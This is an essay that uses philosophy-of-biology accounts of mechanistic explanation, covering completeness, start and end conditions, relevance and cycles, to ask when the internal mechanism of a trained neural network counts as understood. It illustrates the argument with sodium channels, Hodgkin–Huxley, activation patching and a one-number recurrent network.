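# When is a neural network's internal mechanism understood? Completeness, start and end points, and partial explanations

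## What a description of a mechanism contains, in cells and in neural networks

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain the behaviour of trained neural networks by describing what happens inside them. A neural network is a program that runs on a large collection of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers little by little until the program does its task well, but nobody writes down a method for doing the task. Researchers have to look for the method afterwards with measurements and experiments, roughly as a physiologist studies an organ.

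Philosophers of biology have long studied what a description of a mechanism must contain to explain anything. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that interpretability researchers seek the same kind of explanation these philosophers analyse, one that traces a phenomenon to the organised causal interaction of parts. The phenomenon is the behaviour to be explained, stated with the range of conditions under which it occurs. An account is a description of the mechanism offered as the explanation.

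You can predict a phenomenon without being able to describe its mechanism. The entry on mechanistic explanation in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the standard example of a falling barometer, which lets you forecast a storm but does not help cause it. This distinction matters more for neural networks than for weather, because anyone with a copy of a network can predict its output perfectly by running it.

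### A definition and a sodium channel

In *Thinking About Mechanisms*, the philosophers Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) defined a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce changes, which lead from set-up conditions at the start to termination conditions at the finish. Much of the later discussion starts from this definition. Entities are things, such as a neurotransmitter molecule and its receptor. Activities are what those things do, such as bind, repel or rotate. Organisation covers where the parts sit, which way they face, and the order and speed of their activities. If a biologist writes a mechanism as A → B → C, each arrow stands for an activity, and these activities provide the explanation. If nobody can name the activity an arrow stands for, the explanation has a gap at that step.

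Later philosophers loosened the definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a "minimal" version, now widely used, which requires only parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for the phenomenon. Its proponents dropped regularity to include mechanisms that work only once or erratically. The minimal version also does not mention a start or a finish. The older definition is more useful for neural networks. They meet its regularity requirement almost automatically, since a network with fixed weights computes the same output from the same input every time, and because it requires set-up and termination conditions, anyone describing a mechanism must state them.

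Machamer and colleagues illustrate their definition with a nerve cell. The phenomenon to be explained is the depolarisation of the axon terminal, the far end of the fibre along which the neuron sends its signals. When a neuron is at rest, the inside of its membrane is at about −70 millivolts relative to the outside. Depolarisation is a shift of this voltage in the positive direction, and it can take the inside to about +50 millivolts. It happens when positively charged sodium ions enter the cell through protein channels in the membrane.

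The description begins with the set-up conditions at a single moment, followed by four activities. A wave of depolarisation is already spreading along the axon, and sodium concentration differs between the inside and outside of the cell. Two structural features of the channel protein matter. A corkscrew-shaped stretch with evenly spaced positive charges acts as a voltage gate, and a hairpin turn with its own charge pattern will line the pore. Temperature, acidity and the absence of interfering drugs are also set-up conditions, though textbooks tend to omit them.

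1. The spreading depolarisation repels the positive charges on the corkscrew.
2. The corkscrew rotates about its axis, and a pore opens through the membrane.
3. The protein bends as a result, which moves the hairpins into the pore, where their charges make the channel selective for sodium.
4. Sodium ions move through the pore into the cell.

The termination condition is a higher concentration of sodium inside the cell, and with it a higher membrane voltage. It is easy to see from this list what a gap would be. Strike out the third step and the account still explains why a hole opens in the membrane, but no longer why sodium in particular comes through it. (The picture is an idealisation that Machamer and colleagues drew from a 1992 textbook, so its value is as a specimen of the form, not as current channel biology. They also note that the four steps are really one continuous process.)

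Researchers choose where this account starts and ends. The wave of depolarisation has causes further up the axon, and the neuron releases neurotransmitter after the terminal depolarises. Machamer and colleagues stop at the raised voltage because they treat depolarisation as a single process that ends there. Other end points that scientists favour include rest, equilibrium and the making of a product. Darden (2008), in *Mechanisms and Models*, adds that when a mechanism runs in a cycle, investigators may choose its start and end points purely for convenience.

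### Where a description stops and what it leaves blank

The account of the channel uses the word "repels" without explaining electrostatic repulsion. Machamer and colleagues call stopping at such a point "bottoming out". Mechanisms nest inside one another. The opening of the channel is part of depolarisation, which is part of signalling between neurons. Each field stops at the parts it treats as basic for its purposes. Molecular biologists stop at large molecules, small molecules and ions, and at a short list of activities such as turning, bonding and diffusing. They rarely use quantum mechanics to explain a chemical bond, although some problem might one day require it.

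Where a description of a mechanism stops depends on the field and can change, but Darden points out that the stopping place need not be arbitrary. DNA replication works because bases with particular shapes and weak charges pair with their complements. Entities much smaller or larger than molecules do not have the shapes and charges to do this, so there is a reason for a description of replication to stop at the bases.

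Descriptions also leave out details above the bottom level, and it matters greatly whether anyone could fill them in. The diagram DNA → RNA → protein is a mechanism schema. It is very abstract, but biologists know the molecules and activities behind each arrow and can specify them for a given organism. A mechanism sketch has gaps that nobody can fill yet. Darden distinguishes black, grey and glass boxes. A black box marks a missing component whose function is also unknown. With a grey box, researchers know or conjecture the function but not the entities and activities that carry it out. A glass box has components supported by good evidence, and a schema consists entirely of glass boxes.

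Machamer and colleagues' main historical case is protein synthesis. In 1953 the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a diagram that showed the source of energy and the site in the cell where proteins form. It was only a sketch, because it had no step that puts the amino acids (the building blocks of a protein) in the right order. The next year, James Watson suggested that RNA might order them with holes of various shapes, each of which fits a different amino acid. His proposal filled the gap in Zamecnik's diagram with an entity and an activity, but it was wrong. Ribosomes, the particles on which proteins form, contain most of a cell's RNA, and that RNA turned out to be very similar in species whose DNA differs widely, so it could hardly have the different holes needed for different proteins. The real ordering depends on messenger RNA and transfer RNA, which biologists had not yet discovered.

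Machamer and colleagues say that Watson's holes did make protein synthesis intelligible, by showing how it might happen, and that an account can be intelligible without being correct. That seems right, but it means that an account of a neural network can have a verb on every arrow and still describe a different mechanism from the one in the network.

### Weights, activations and interventions

In its simplest form, a neural network passes numbers through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum, often one that replaces negative values with zero. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay fixed. A unit's activation is the number it produces for a particular input, so it can change from one input to the next. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, text enters as tokens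 (words or pieces of words), and the network computes a list of activations for every token at every layer.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) defines a component as anything in the network that takes in a signal and puts out an activation, from a single unit to a whole layer. A circuit is a subset of components and connections causally responsible for a given behaviour. Researchers test whether a component belongs in the circuit by changing its activation and observing the effect on the output. Ablation neutralises the component by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many inputs. An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, replaces the component's activation with its activation on a different input.

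*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example. A language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the first prompt and stores its activations, then runs the second prompt twice, once unchanged and once with a stored activation pasted in at one layer and token. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the two prompts in this context. If the answer doesn't change, the difference lay elsewhere.

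Experimenters take the replacement from another real input because the rest of the network may never receive a zero there in normal operation. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), activations from other inputs of the same task avoid this problem, but the experimenter has to find suitable pairs of inputs.

If swapping activations in one part of a network changes its answer, that does not show that the answer is determined only there. Cirillo and colleagues ran a sound-classifying network on a recording of rain and replaced some of its activations with those from a recording of a vacuum cleaner. Swapping activations in the network's first block raised the score for "vacuum cleaner" from 0.002 to 7.753 and changed the answer. The same swap in the second block alone, or in the third alone, also changed the answer.

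We also can't tell what a component does just from its effect on the output. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish causal relevance from causal role, using an example from songbirds. Briefly silencing a certain song region in a zebra finch's brain disrupts its singing at once, but the song recovers if the region is permanently destroyed. The sudden silencing had upset other circuits downstream, so the disruption was poor evidence about what the region itself contributes. Ablations in language models are also hard to interpret because later components can partly compensate for the ablated one, by an amount that varies with the input.

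### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network handles its input one step at a time and feeds its own state back into itself. Its defining equation is the update rule

$$h(t+1) = f\big(W\,h(t) + U\,x(t)\big).$$

Here $x(t)$ is the input at step $t$, and $h(t)$ is the hidden state, the list of numbers that the network carries from one step to the next. $W$ and $U$ are tables of weights, the same at every step, and $f$ is a simple function that acts on each number separately. The recurrent models in *AlgZoo*, the Alignment Research Center's collection of tiny trained networks, have exactly this form. Their hidden state starts at zero, $f$ replaces negative values with zero, and the output is the last hidden state multiplied by a third table of weights.

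The smallest case has a single number as its hidden state. Let $W$ and $U$ both equal 1, let $f$ replace negatives with zero, and start from $h(0) = 0$. The inputs 2, −5, 3 give the states 2, 0, 3. The same numbers in a different order, 3, 2, −5, give 3, 5, 0. The network computes a running total that cannot fall below zero, but this description depends on where one starts and stops. If the first sequence starts from $h(0) = 10$, the states are 12, 7, 10, and the floor at zero has no effect. If the original run stops after two steps, the final state is 0 instead of 3.

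The loop also somewhat complicates the idea of a circuit. Cirillo and colleagues define circuits on a graph in which activations never return to an earlier node. Researchers get such a graph from a recurrent network by unrolling it, which means writing out its steps as a chain of fixed length with the same weights in every link.

### Matching the two vocabularies

The biological terms carry over to a recurrent network fairly well.

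| Term | Sodium channel | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| Phenomenon | Depolarisation of the axon terminal | A pattern of outputs over a stated range of inputs |
| Set-up conditions | Spreading depolarisation, channel structure, sodium concentrations, temperature, acidity | Input distribution, initial state h(0), weights |
| Activities | Repelling, rotating, bending, diffusing | Multiplying, adding, applying f, and whatever larger operations these make up |
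| Termination conditions | More sodium inside, higher voltage | The output read at a given step |
| Bottom level | Molecules and ions | Unsettled |

The input distribution, meaning which inputs occur and how often, is the easiest part of the description to forget. An account of the running-total network that holds only for positive inputs, where the network does plain addition, describes a different phenomenon.

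Machamer and colleagues would object to some of the wording in the right-hand column, because they deliberately avoid "inputs" and "outputs". Most of what belongs in the set-up, such as the shape of the corkscrew, is part of the mechanism rather than something that enters it. Sodium that has collected inside a cell is not an output, because it has not come out. The objection to "inputs" also applies to networks, where the weights and the initial state belong in the set-up but are not inputs. The objection to "outputs" has less force there, because someone does read a result off a network, at a step that someone chose.

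The fit is worst in the bottom row. A protein is a fairly obvious choice of part. In a network the obvious parts are units, weights and attention heads (the components of a transformer that move information between tokens), but Williams and colleagues observe that these often don't correspond to any meaningful function. Researchers therefore look for parts that spread across many units. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one correct way to divide a network into parts, and would judge a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand. A description could always stop at the arithmetic instead. Every arrow would then have a verb, but the same few verbs would describe every network, whatever it does.

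### Full access without an explanation

Zamecnik and Watson were stuck because no one had yet discovered messenger RNA or transfer RNA. A neural network has no undiscovered parts of this kind. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) note that researchers have all the weights, the full architecture, exact observations, perfectly repeatable experiments, and the ability to alter any activation at any moment to any precision from the outset. They conclude that understanding is still elusive.

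Darden describes biologists moving from black boxes to grey to glass as they first work out what function something must have and then find the thing that has it. This order doesn't fit neural networks, where researchers can inspect every component from the start but don't know its function. Her scheme has no colour for a unit whose weights are all known but whose role is not.

The contrast with biology is only partial. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) points to the worm *C. elegans*. Biologists have had a complete map of its nerve cells and their connections since 1986, but the map has not given them a full account of how the worm turns sensation into behaviour. A wiring map leaves out how strongly one cell drives another, though, so the worm is still partly a case of missing detail. The same work's other example, a microprocessor, is closer to a neural network. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad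 Kording ran three video games on a chip with about 3,510 transistors, whose connections were all known, and applied the standard analyses of neuroscience. They found statistically real patterns but never recovered the chip's functional blocks, such as its arithmetic unit and its instruction decoder. They could tell that they had failed because engineers had designed the chip and knew the answer. Nobody designed the method inside a trained network, so there is no blueprint to check an account against.

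Even small networks can be hard to explain in full. ARC has published networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, which its researchers offer as hard test cases for complete explanations.

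## Whether any description of a mechanism is complete

Whether a description of a mechanism can be complete depends on what "complete" means. An exhaustive description would include every detail of the system, whether or not it matters to the phenomenon. For a nerve cell, that would include the position of every atom in the membrane, so nobody will ever write one. A gap-free account only has to name an activity for every step from the set-up to the termination conditions. Biology textbooks contain many such accounts, including the four steps of the sodium channel. An account can also be complete in the sense that it includes all the details relevant to the phenomenon. Whether anyone achieves this depends a great deal on how they state the phenomenon.

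A description of a mechanism can have no gaps and still omit relevant facts. The account of the sodium channel, for example, leaves out how fast the pore opens and what closes it again, both of which are relevant to explaining the timing of a nerve signal. An exhaustive description would include those facts along with a huge number of irrelevant ones, without indicating which facts are relevant.

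### Complete by the standards of a field

Machamer and colleagues call a description of a mechanism complete when it has no gaps, meaning that every step is intelligible. The entities and activities that make the steps intelligible need only be ones "acceptable to a field at a time". They don't require every detail, and they observe that scientists usually want to know about a type of mechanism and have little interest in all the particulars of one instance.

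The kinds of activity that scientists accept in an explanation have changed a lot since the seventeenth century, when natural philosophers who followed Galileo explained things with the activities of simple machines, such as pushing, fitting and colliding. Chemists and electricians later added new forces, and nineteenth-century scientists added energy. Molecular biologists accept all these kinds of activity, so they find nothing missing at the step where the spreading depolarisation repels the charges on the corkscrew. A strict seventeenth-century mechanist would probably have seen a gap there, since nothing touches the corkscrew. Machamer and colleagues expect scientists to discover further kinds of activity, so an account that is incomplete now can become complete, in their sense, without being changed.

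### Craver's ideal and the Hodgkin and Huxley equation

Carl Craver, one of those authors, later set a more demanding standard in *When mechanistic models explain* (2006). He places descriptions of mechanisms on a continuum from sketches, which have gaps, to the ideally complete description, which includes every entity, property, activity and feature of organisation relevant to every aspect of the phenomenon. He thinks few if any models are ideally complete, and that one that was would be much too unwieldy for prediction or control. For ordinary purposes he uses a weaker standard, by which a model is pragmatically complete if it meets the needs of whoever asked for the explanation. That person decides what the phenomenon is and how much detail is enough, but Craver holds that whether a given fact is relevant to that phenomenon is as objective as anything else.

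His main case is the model that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952. The phenomenon is the action potential, the electrical pulse that travels along a nerve fibre. The voltage across the membrane rises steeply, drops below its resting level and then recovers. From experiments on the giant axon of the squid, they arrived at an equation for the total current $I$ across the membrane:

$$I = C_M\frac{dV}{dt} + G_K n^4 (V - V_K) + G_{Na}\, m^3 h\, (V - V_{Na}) + G_l (V - V_l)$$

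The first term is the current that charges the membrane, and the others are the currents of potassium, sodium, and the remaining ions that leak through. In each ion current, $G$ is the membrane's largest possible conductance for the ion, and the bracket measures how far the voltage is from the level at which the ion has no net flow. The variables $n$, $m$ and $h$ change with voltage and time and set how much of the conductance is available at a given moment. (This $h$ is not a hidden state.) One can derive the shape, speed and threshold of the pulse from the equation, as well as the period afterwards when the fibre responds less readily.

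The work won a Nobel Prize, but Hodgkin and Huxley denied that the equation explained how the membrane changes its permeability. They had chosen the variables and their powers to fit the data. They could have used one variable for sodium, but used two because that made the curves easier to fit. Physically, $m^3h$ can naturally be read as the probability that three "activation" particles have all moved into position while no blocking particle is in the way. Hodgkin and Huxley tentatively had this picture in mind, but they said that the equation's success was no evidence for it, because equations of a very different form would probably have predicted the membrane's behaviour equally well. Craver calls such a picture a how-possibly model, and Watson's holes in RNA were another example.

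Filling in the missing part took decades. In the 1960s Bertil Hille and Clay Armstrong began to argue that ions pass through pores in proteins, which they called channels, and that gates open and close them. Hille recalls that at the Biophysical Society's meetings between 1965 and 1973, prominent scientists routinely stood up and asked anyone who said "channel" to declare first that the word had no mechanistic implications. "Channel" was then what Craver calls a filler term, a name for a process nobody could yet describe. Biochemists have since isolated the channels and worked out their sequences, and the word now refers to something specific.

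Craver lists "encode", "process", "represent" and "inhibit" among common filler terms, which he finds harmless as long as everyone remembers that they are placeholders. Interpretability researchers use most of these words constantly, so they are in real danger of forgetting this. If someone labels an arrow from one layer to another "encodes the subject of the sentence", the diagram looks complete, but it doesn't specify any operation that could be checked against the weights.

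Craver also defines the phenomenon very broadly. To characterise the action potential fully, you have to know what prevents it (the poison tetrodotoxin does, by blocking sodium channels), what modifies it, such as the diameter of the fibre, and how the membrane behaves under laboratory conditions that never occur in a living squid. The phenomenon also includes by-products, such as the gating charge, a very small amount of charge that moves across the membrane when a sodium channel's corkscrew rotates. The gating charge apparently plays no part in the cell's signalling, but every competing model of the voltage sensor has to account for it.

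This is a good way to tell rival accounts apart, since two may agree about the normal pulse and disagree about the gating charge. But "every aspect of the phenomenon" then covers so many conditions and by-products that the ideally complete description starts to look like an exhaustive one.

### More details, or more relevant details

Several philosophers have objected on roughly these grounds. *From mechanisms to mechanistic explanatory texts* (Kohár, 2018), a talk that collects the main passages of the dispute, quotes Robert Batterman and Collin Rice, who object that on the mechanists' view a more detailed and accurate model always explains more. Arnon Levy similarly argues that if mechanists have to call Hodgkin and Huxley's model a sketch, it is because they have no category for a model that leaves out detail on purpose and explains better as a result.

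Craver seems to have the better case on the history. Hodgkin and Huxley did try to find out how the membrane changes its permeability. After one proposed mechanism failed, they settled for what Hodgkin called a "more pedestrian aim". Levy's general point still holds, since many other models leave out structure deliberately.

Craver denies holding that more detail is always better. His 2007 book, as quoted in Baumgartner and Casini's *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* (2025), asks for "all and only" the relevant components, activities, properties and features of organisation, which excludes irrelevant detail. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, he also points out that scientists have legitimate pragmatic reasons to omit details. Siegel and Craver, in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*,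 set a much lower threshold, which is that a model explaining how a system works has to reveal something about the mechanism beneath the behaviour, but not everything.

This defence depends on what "relevant" means, which Craver and David Kaplan tried to make precise in a 2020 article. They define a phenomenon as a contrast, so an explanation always addresses why P occurs rather than some alternative P'. For each such contrast, they define the Salmon-complete mechanism, named after the philosopher Wesley Salmon, as the set that contains every factor constitutively relevant to the contrast between P and P', and nothing else. Craver, Glennan and Povich write in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* that something is constitutively relevant to a phenomenon when it is part of "the mechanism responsible for that phenomenon". For a contrast, the practical test is whether changing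 the factor would turn P into P'. If P is a nerve pulse and P' is no pulse, sodium channels are relevant because blocking them with tetrodotoxin stops the pulse.

Craver and Kaplan then replace "more details are better" with a weaker norm. Of two models, the one with more relevant details about the Salmon-complete mechanism better explains the contrast between P and P', other things being equal. A detail that makes no difference to that contrast does not improve the explanation.

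This removes the padding but creates another problem. Kohár gives the example of a car travelling at 90 kilometres an hour. We can contrast this speed with 88, with 80 or with standing still, and on Craver and Kaplan's definition each contrast has its own mechanism. Two of these three mechanisms probably consist of exactly the same parts. Since the possible contrasts are endless, one car has an unlimited number of mechanisms, many of them identical. Kohár adds that scientists don't count mechanisms this way, but use one model to answer questions about many contrasts.

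Kohár and Krickel (2020), in *Compare and Contrast*, call this the Multiplication of Mechanisms Problem and argue that Craver and Kaplan's reply needs modification. They also raise two challenges that remain after the modification. First, it is unclear how to determine what is relevant to a contrast. Second, the demand for more detail can return at lower levels. Even if we include only relevant parts, those parts have parts of their own, so we need a way to decide how far down to go.

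Kohár's own solution separates the mechanism, descriptions of it and explanatory texts. The mechanism is a real process in the world, one for each broadly defined phenomenon. A description of it can be more or less complete. An explanatory text answers a particular question, and the contrast belongs to the text. To explain why a car is doing 90 rather than 80, you cite a component, such as the throttle, that would have the car doing 80 if it were different. You can often write such an answer from an incomplete description. This seems the better arrangement. It also supports Hochstein's complaint in *Mechanistic Mayhem* that many disputes in this area conflate questions about mechanisms, representations of them and explanation.

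### Four models of one neuron

All these norms assume that we already know what the parts are. Franklin-Hall (2016) challenges that assumption in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, using four models of the same phenomenon, in which a neuron releases neurotransmitter at one end when, and only when, it encounters neurotransmitter at the other.

The standard model of a neuron describes receptors, channels and ions, as in a textbook. A second model replaces an early step with a side effect. Whenever neurotransmitter binds, the membrane nearby vibrates slightly, and calcium later enters the far end of the cell. This sequence is accurate, but the vibration causes nothing. A third, more awkward model divides the neuron into four big chunks. Neurotransmitter changes the state of the first chunk, which changes the next, and so on until the last one releases neurotransmitter.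 A fourth model describes every atom in the neuron.

Franklin-Hall accepts that the standard model is good and the others are bad, but argues that mechanists have no principle that explains why. The quarter-neurons are the most interesting case, because everything in that model is true and causal. Craver's four tests for real parts are that they should be detectable with independent instruments, possible to manipulate, present under normal conditions and fairly stable in their properties. Quarter-neurons pass all four. You can measure their properties with the usual equipment, and you can change one quarter-neuron to affect something else. They exist in healthy cells, and the properties that let them pass on the signal are about as stable as the neuron's behaviour as a whole.

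Craver's further test, mutual manipulability, requires influence in both directions. Changing the part should change what the whole does, and activating the whole should change what the part does. Quarter-neurons pass this test too. Triggering any one of them can make the neuron release neurotransmitter, and exposing the neuron to neurotransmitter changes the state of all four. Franklin-Hall criticises the idea that the proper parts are simply the ones scientists use, comparing it to defining a species as whatever taxonomists recognise as one.

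Craver could reply that the standard model lets us answer more questions about what would happen if things were different. We can't use the quarter-neuron model to predict what tetrodotoxin would do, for example. That is true, but by this measure the atomic model should be better than the standard model, and almost nobody wants to say that it is. Franklin-Hall similarly argues that if we gain something by breaking a neuron into its parts, we should apparently gain more by breaking up the parts too.

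I think this criticism of completeness norms succeeds both against the norm that an account have no gaps and against the norm that it include all the relevant details. Someone who describes a neuron by dividing it into quarters can still name a cause at every step and include every quarter that makes a difference. The norms specify what to include once we have chosen the parts, but give little help in choosing them.

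### Abstraction in an ideal explanation

So far both sides have mostly treated omission as a matter of convenience. Boone and Piccinini (2016), in *Mechanistic Abstraction*, argue that even an ideally complete explanation leaves things out, because some kinds of abstraction identify what the mechanism is. The phenomenon to be explained is usually general, such as the release of neurotransmitter by countless neurons, no two of which are alike in every detail. A set of components, with some of their causal powers and in certain relations, produces the general phenomenon. A description of these is complete even if it omits everything else.

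This gives a principled reason to prefer the textbook to the atomic model. Atom positions differ from neuron to neuron, so a list of them describes one cell but not what all neurons have in common. It is a weaker reason to prefer the textbook to a description in terms of quarter-neurons, since every neuron has four quarters.

An abstract account isn't necessarily general, however. Machamer and colleagues point out that most protein synthesis in most species follows DNA → RNA → protein, but some RNA viruses go directly from RNA to protein, and retroviruses go from RNA to DNA, back to RNA and then to protein. The diagrams for these viruses are as abstract as the standard one but cover far fewer cases.

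### Which of the arguments apply to neural networks

The simplest reason to call a biological description incomplete is that nobody has found all the parts. Hodgkin and Huxley were in this position. The argument fails for a trained network, since the weights and the program that runs them are already an exhaustive description of the computation. (It is not an exhaustive description of the computer, but the voltages on the chip matter here only if they alter a number, for instance through rounding.)

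That description also has no gaps at the level of arithmetic. Whether it meets Machamer and colleagues' standard depends on what the field accepts as a basic activity. If arithmetic is enough, every network already comes with a complete description of its mechanism. If researchers require larger operations, such as finding an earlier name in the text and copying it, the description has gaps wherever nobody can say which operation the arithmetic carries out.

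Missing information remains a problem for explaining how a network came about. Siegel and Craver distinguish explanations of how something came about from explanations of how it works. To explain why a kidney regulates the concentration of the blood, you can describe its development and evolution, or what its parts are doing now. A network's weights are relevant to how it works now. To explain why training produced this network rather than another, you need the training data and procedure, which the file of weights does not contain.

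The argument from relevance applies fully to networks. A file of weights contains all the details that matter to a behaviour but doesn't separate them from the ones that don't, so it satisfies the "all" in Craver's "all and only" but not the "only". Researchers have to find the relevant components by experiment, and here Franklin-Hall's objection is more troublesome than it is in biology, because nobody can write down the atomic model of a neuron, whereas researchers start with the corresponding model of a network. The network equivalent of a quarter of a neuron is also easy to find. In Cirillo and colleagues' sound classifier, swapping the activations of one large block was enough to change the answer, so a block passes the manipulation test as easily as a quarter of a neuron does, and we learn about as little from it.

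Full access to a network doesn't settle what the phenomenon is either. Almost every item on Craver's list of conditions applies to networks too. An account might cover only a network's behaviour on ordinary text, or it might also cover inputs where that behaviour breaks down, or what happens after an ablation. By-products are particularly useful because researchers can record every activation. If two accounts predict the same outputs but only one correctly predicts some activation that has no effect on the output, we have a reason to prefer that one. Completeness can also be judged quantitatively. The philosopher Tudor Baetu asks whether the parts described are enough to produce the phenomenon in the right amount, and surprise accounting measures in bits how much an explanation leaves unexplained.

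Abstraction also remains, and it may be easier to study in networks than in cells. Suppose a researcher successfully trains a hundred networks on one task from different random starting weights. An account of one network's exact output has to include its particular weights. But the exact values can't explain the ability that all hundred share, because they differ from network to network. Boone and Piccinini's argument then gives a reason to leave them out of even an ideal account of that ability. The researcher still has to check that the networks work alike, because they could reach the same answers in different ways, as the viruses and the cells do with proteins.

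Miłkowski (2016) argues in *Explanatory completeness and idealization in large brain simulations* that models of complex systems must idealise or risk becoming as complex as the systems they model, a problem known as Bonini's paradox. A copy of a network's weights is the extreme case, since the model is identical to what it models.

### Two contrasts in a network with one number

The running-total network from earlier is small enough to try all this out on. As before, $W$ and $U$ are both 1, $f$ supplies the floor, and the state starts at zero. We can change three things.

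| Change | States for the inputs 2, −5, 3 |
|---|---|
| None | 2, 0, 3 |
| $f$ leaves every number as it is | 2, −3, 0 |
| $U = 2$ | 4, 0, 6 |
| $W = 3$ | 2, 1, 6 |

Let P be the floored running total that the network computes on every possible sequence of inputs. The first contrast is with a plain running total, which can go negative. If $f$ is replaced with the identity function, the network computes the plain total. No change to $W$ or $U$ could have this effect, because the state never becomes negative while $f$ is in place. The explanation of why the network computes P rather than a plain total therefore involves only $f$.

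Another contrast is between P and the same floored total at twice the size. Setting $U$ to 2 produces the doubled total on every sequence. Changing $W$ alone can't, because the first number must double too, and at the first step $W$ multiplies a state of zero. Doubling the output of $f$ instead works for one step and then overshoots, since the inputs 1, 1 should give 2, 4 but give 2, 6. So the answer here mentions $U$, although an account without $U$ would have been adequate for the other contrast.

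The network's update rule, with these values filled in, is enough to answer both questions and any other question about how changes to the network would alter its outputs. It has no gaps at the level of arithmetic and contains everything relevant, so a network this small can have a complete description. Kohár's endless contrasts don't change this, because the same description covers them all and only the answers differ.

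Which components are relevant can change when we narrow the phenomenon to a single run. Suppose we want to explain why the network ends at 3 rather than 6 on the inputs 2, −5, 3. Setting $U$ to 2 would give 6, as before, but so would setting $W$ to 3. $W$ is therefore relevant to the doubling of this one output, even though it is irrelevant to the doubling of the whole behaviour. Its relevance here also depends on how big a change we allow, since the run still ends at 3 with any $W$ up to 2.5. This is a small example of Kohár and Krickel's worry about relevance, which also applies to activation-patching experiments on a single pair of prompts. A component that makes the difference there may make no such difference to the general behaviour.

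The starting state also matters. When the same run begins at 10, the floor never affects it, so $f$, which was the whole answer to the first contrast, is irrelevant.

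## Where a mechanism starts and ends when it runs in a cycle

In the running-total network, changing the starting state alone made one part irrelevant. Biologists also have to choose where a mechanism starts. Machamer and colleagues say that scientists idealise the results of earlier processes into a static slice of time and treat it as the beginning.

Machamer and colleagues give two reasons for treating a state as the end. It may be what researchers set out to understand or make, such as a finished protein, or it may be the last stage of a single process, such as the raised voltage in the sodium channel example. They also use start and finish conditions, along with parts, activities and functional roles, to tell one mechanism from another, so if you choose a different finish, you may be describing a different mechanism.

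The end points of DNA replication are easy to find. Darden describes it as a mechanism that begins with one double helix and ends with two. The helix unwinds, each half serves as a template, and complementary bases line up along it. This process also repeats, because the new helices can be copied in turn. But each round adds a helix, so you can tell that a round is over by counting them.

Darden nevertheless describes beginnings and ends in general as "more or less arbitrarily chosen". Her remark that convenience alone may settle the choice in a cycle concedes more than it appears to. The choice of start determines what goes into the set-up, which an account doesn't explain, so convenience could determine what gets explained and what is assumed.

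### What a start-to-finish description hides

Bechtel (2011), in *Mechanism and Biological Explanation*, argues that defining a mechanism by its start and finish conditions imposes a sequence on its activities, which is a deeper problem than where to start. He accepts that this is natural, since people imagine changes one after another, and that scientists usually need a sequential account before they can notice departures from it. Machamer and colleagues mention "forks, joins, or cycles", but Bechtel objects that they treat a cycle as a minor variant of a sequence. In a cycle, a later step can change how an earlier one works, so a part may not do the same thing each time its turn comes, as it would in a simple sequence, and you can't predict the behaviour of the whole by going through the steps in your head.

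Fermentation is one of Bechtel's examples. Biochemists usually describe it as a line of reactions that starts with glucose and ends with alcohol. The late reactions produce ATP, the molecule that powers most of the work in a cell, and the early reactions consume some of it. ATP also inhibits phosphofructokinase, an enzyme near the start of the line, while the enzyme's own products stimulate it. These feedback loops can make fermentation oscillate. In 1964, Britton Chance, Ronald Estabrook and A. Ghosh reported that the level of one product in yeast extract rose and fell about once a minute. A list of the reactions doesn't show these oscillations, and Bechtel says that researchers often treat them as noise and average them away.

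A mutant yeast shows that the loops can matter even more than this. Bechtel explains in *Biological Mechanisms* that normal yeast has a brake on the early reactions that consume ATP. The mutant lacks this brake, so it keeps putting ATP into those reactions and fails to grow, even with plenty of glucose and an otherwise intact pathway. The usual linear description of the pathway from glucose to alcohol would be the same for both yeasts, so it can't explain why only one grows.

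It's hard to say where the mechanism behind a daily rhythm begins. Fruit flies have a gene called *per*. The cell copies the gene into messenger RNA and uses the RNA to make a protein, PER, which moves into the nucleus and suppresses the gene. When the cell has broken down enough PER, the gene becomes active again. Copying the gene is no more the beginning of this cycle than breaking down the protein is. The cycle also has no final product or state of rest, because the phenomenon is the rhythm itself. *Towards Mechanism 2.0* (Levy and Bechtel, 2016) points out that oscillators of this kind don't need an input to become active.

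In 1995 Albert Goldbeter tested whether such a loop could sustain a rhythm by writing five differential equations for it. The first one gives the rate of change of $M$, the amount of *per* messenger RNA:

$$\frac{dM}{dt} = v_s\,\frac{K_I^n}{K_I^n + P_N^n} - v_m\,\frac{M}{K_m + M}$$

The first term is the rate of copying of the gene, which slows as $P_N$, the amount of PER in the nucleus, increases. The second is the rate at which the RNA breaks down. The constants $v_s$ and $v_m$ are the maximum rates of the two processes, $n$ sets how sharply PER shuts the gene down, and $K_I$ and $K_m$ are the levels at which PER's inhibition of the gene and the breakdown of the RNA reach half their full strength.

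Goldbeter had to supply starting values to run the equations, so even this account has a start. But with rate constants he considered biologically plausible, the RNA and protein levels kept rising and falling without dying away, and they returned to the same rhythm after a disturbance, a pattern mathematicians call a limit cycle. Slightly different starting values lead to the same rhythm, so the exact choice hardly matters.

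Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen call this approach dynamic mechanistic explanation. Researchers first take the mechanism apart to find its parts and what they do, and then use equations to work out how the parts behave together. Each term in Goldbeter's equation stands for something a known part does, whereas Hodgkin and Huxley chose their variables to fit a curve. Goldbeter's result showed that the loop could keep time, but not that flies rely on this loop alone, and biologists soon found many more components.

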